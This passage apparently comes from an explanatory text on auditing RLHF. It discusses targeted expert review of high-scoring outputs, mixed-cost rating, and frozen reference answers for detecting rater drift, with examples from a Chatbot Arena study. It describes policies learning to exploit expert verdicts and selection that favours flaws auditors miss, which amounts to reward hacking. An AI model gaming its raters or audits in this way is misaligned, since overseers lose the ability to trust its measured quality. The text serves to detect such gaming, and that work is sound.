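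Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare flaws that raters like. In the earlier example, where convincingly wrong answers made up 0.1 per cent of outputs, 150 random checks would have only a 14 per cent chance of finding one. Because those answers had the highest rater scores, an expert who started with the top-rated outputs in a set of 10,000 would see all of them, about ten, first. Real scores are noisier, but the highest-scoring outputs are still a sensible place to look because training will make them more common.

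Not every output needs the full check. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements from raters who see everything with many cheap ones from raters who see only part. However, once expert verdicts enter the reward, the model can learn to exploit them too. The same can happen more slowly if the developer trains many versions and releases the one that does best in the audit, because this selects for flaws that the experts miss. Changing the experts and the questions between audits makes this selection harder.

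### Frozen references

Audits measure the policy's outputs, but the developer also needs to know whether the raters have changed. The developer can check this by including a fixed set of answers in every round. Suppose raters accepted 80 per cent of the policy's answers last year and accept 74 per cent now, while their acceptance of the fixed answers fell from 70 to 62 per cent. If the change in standards affects both sets equally, the policy has improved by about 2 points, even though its acceptance rate fell by 6.

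In the Chatbot Arena study, Chen and colleagues removed most of the rise in "both are bad" votes by subtracting the drift on other models' pairs. But three of the 18 unchanged models still showed a significant upward trend, and one showed a downward trend.

The reference models in that study still received new prompts every month. Chen and colleagues note that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference because the task would also stay the same. They suggest asking raters both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They also suggest reporting corrected and uncorrected results together, since a rise in standards may reflect a real change in what users need.

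The policy cannot alter frozen reference answers, so it cannot directly exploit them. But stable ratings of these answers show only that raters are consistent. Raters who have always overrated fluent mistakes will overrate the same answers every time and appear reliable. The set should therefore include some answers that experts have already found to be wrong but convincing. New answers should be added as audits uncover new flaws, because references from early rounds contain only the mistakes that early policies made.
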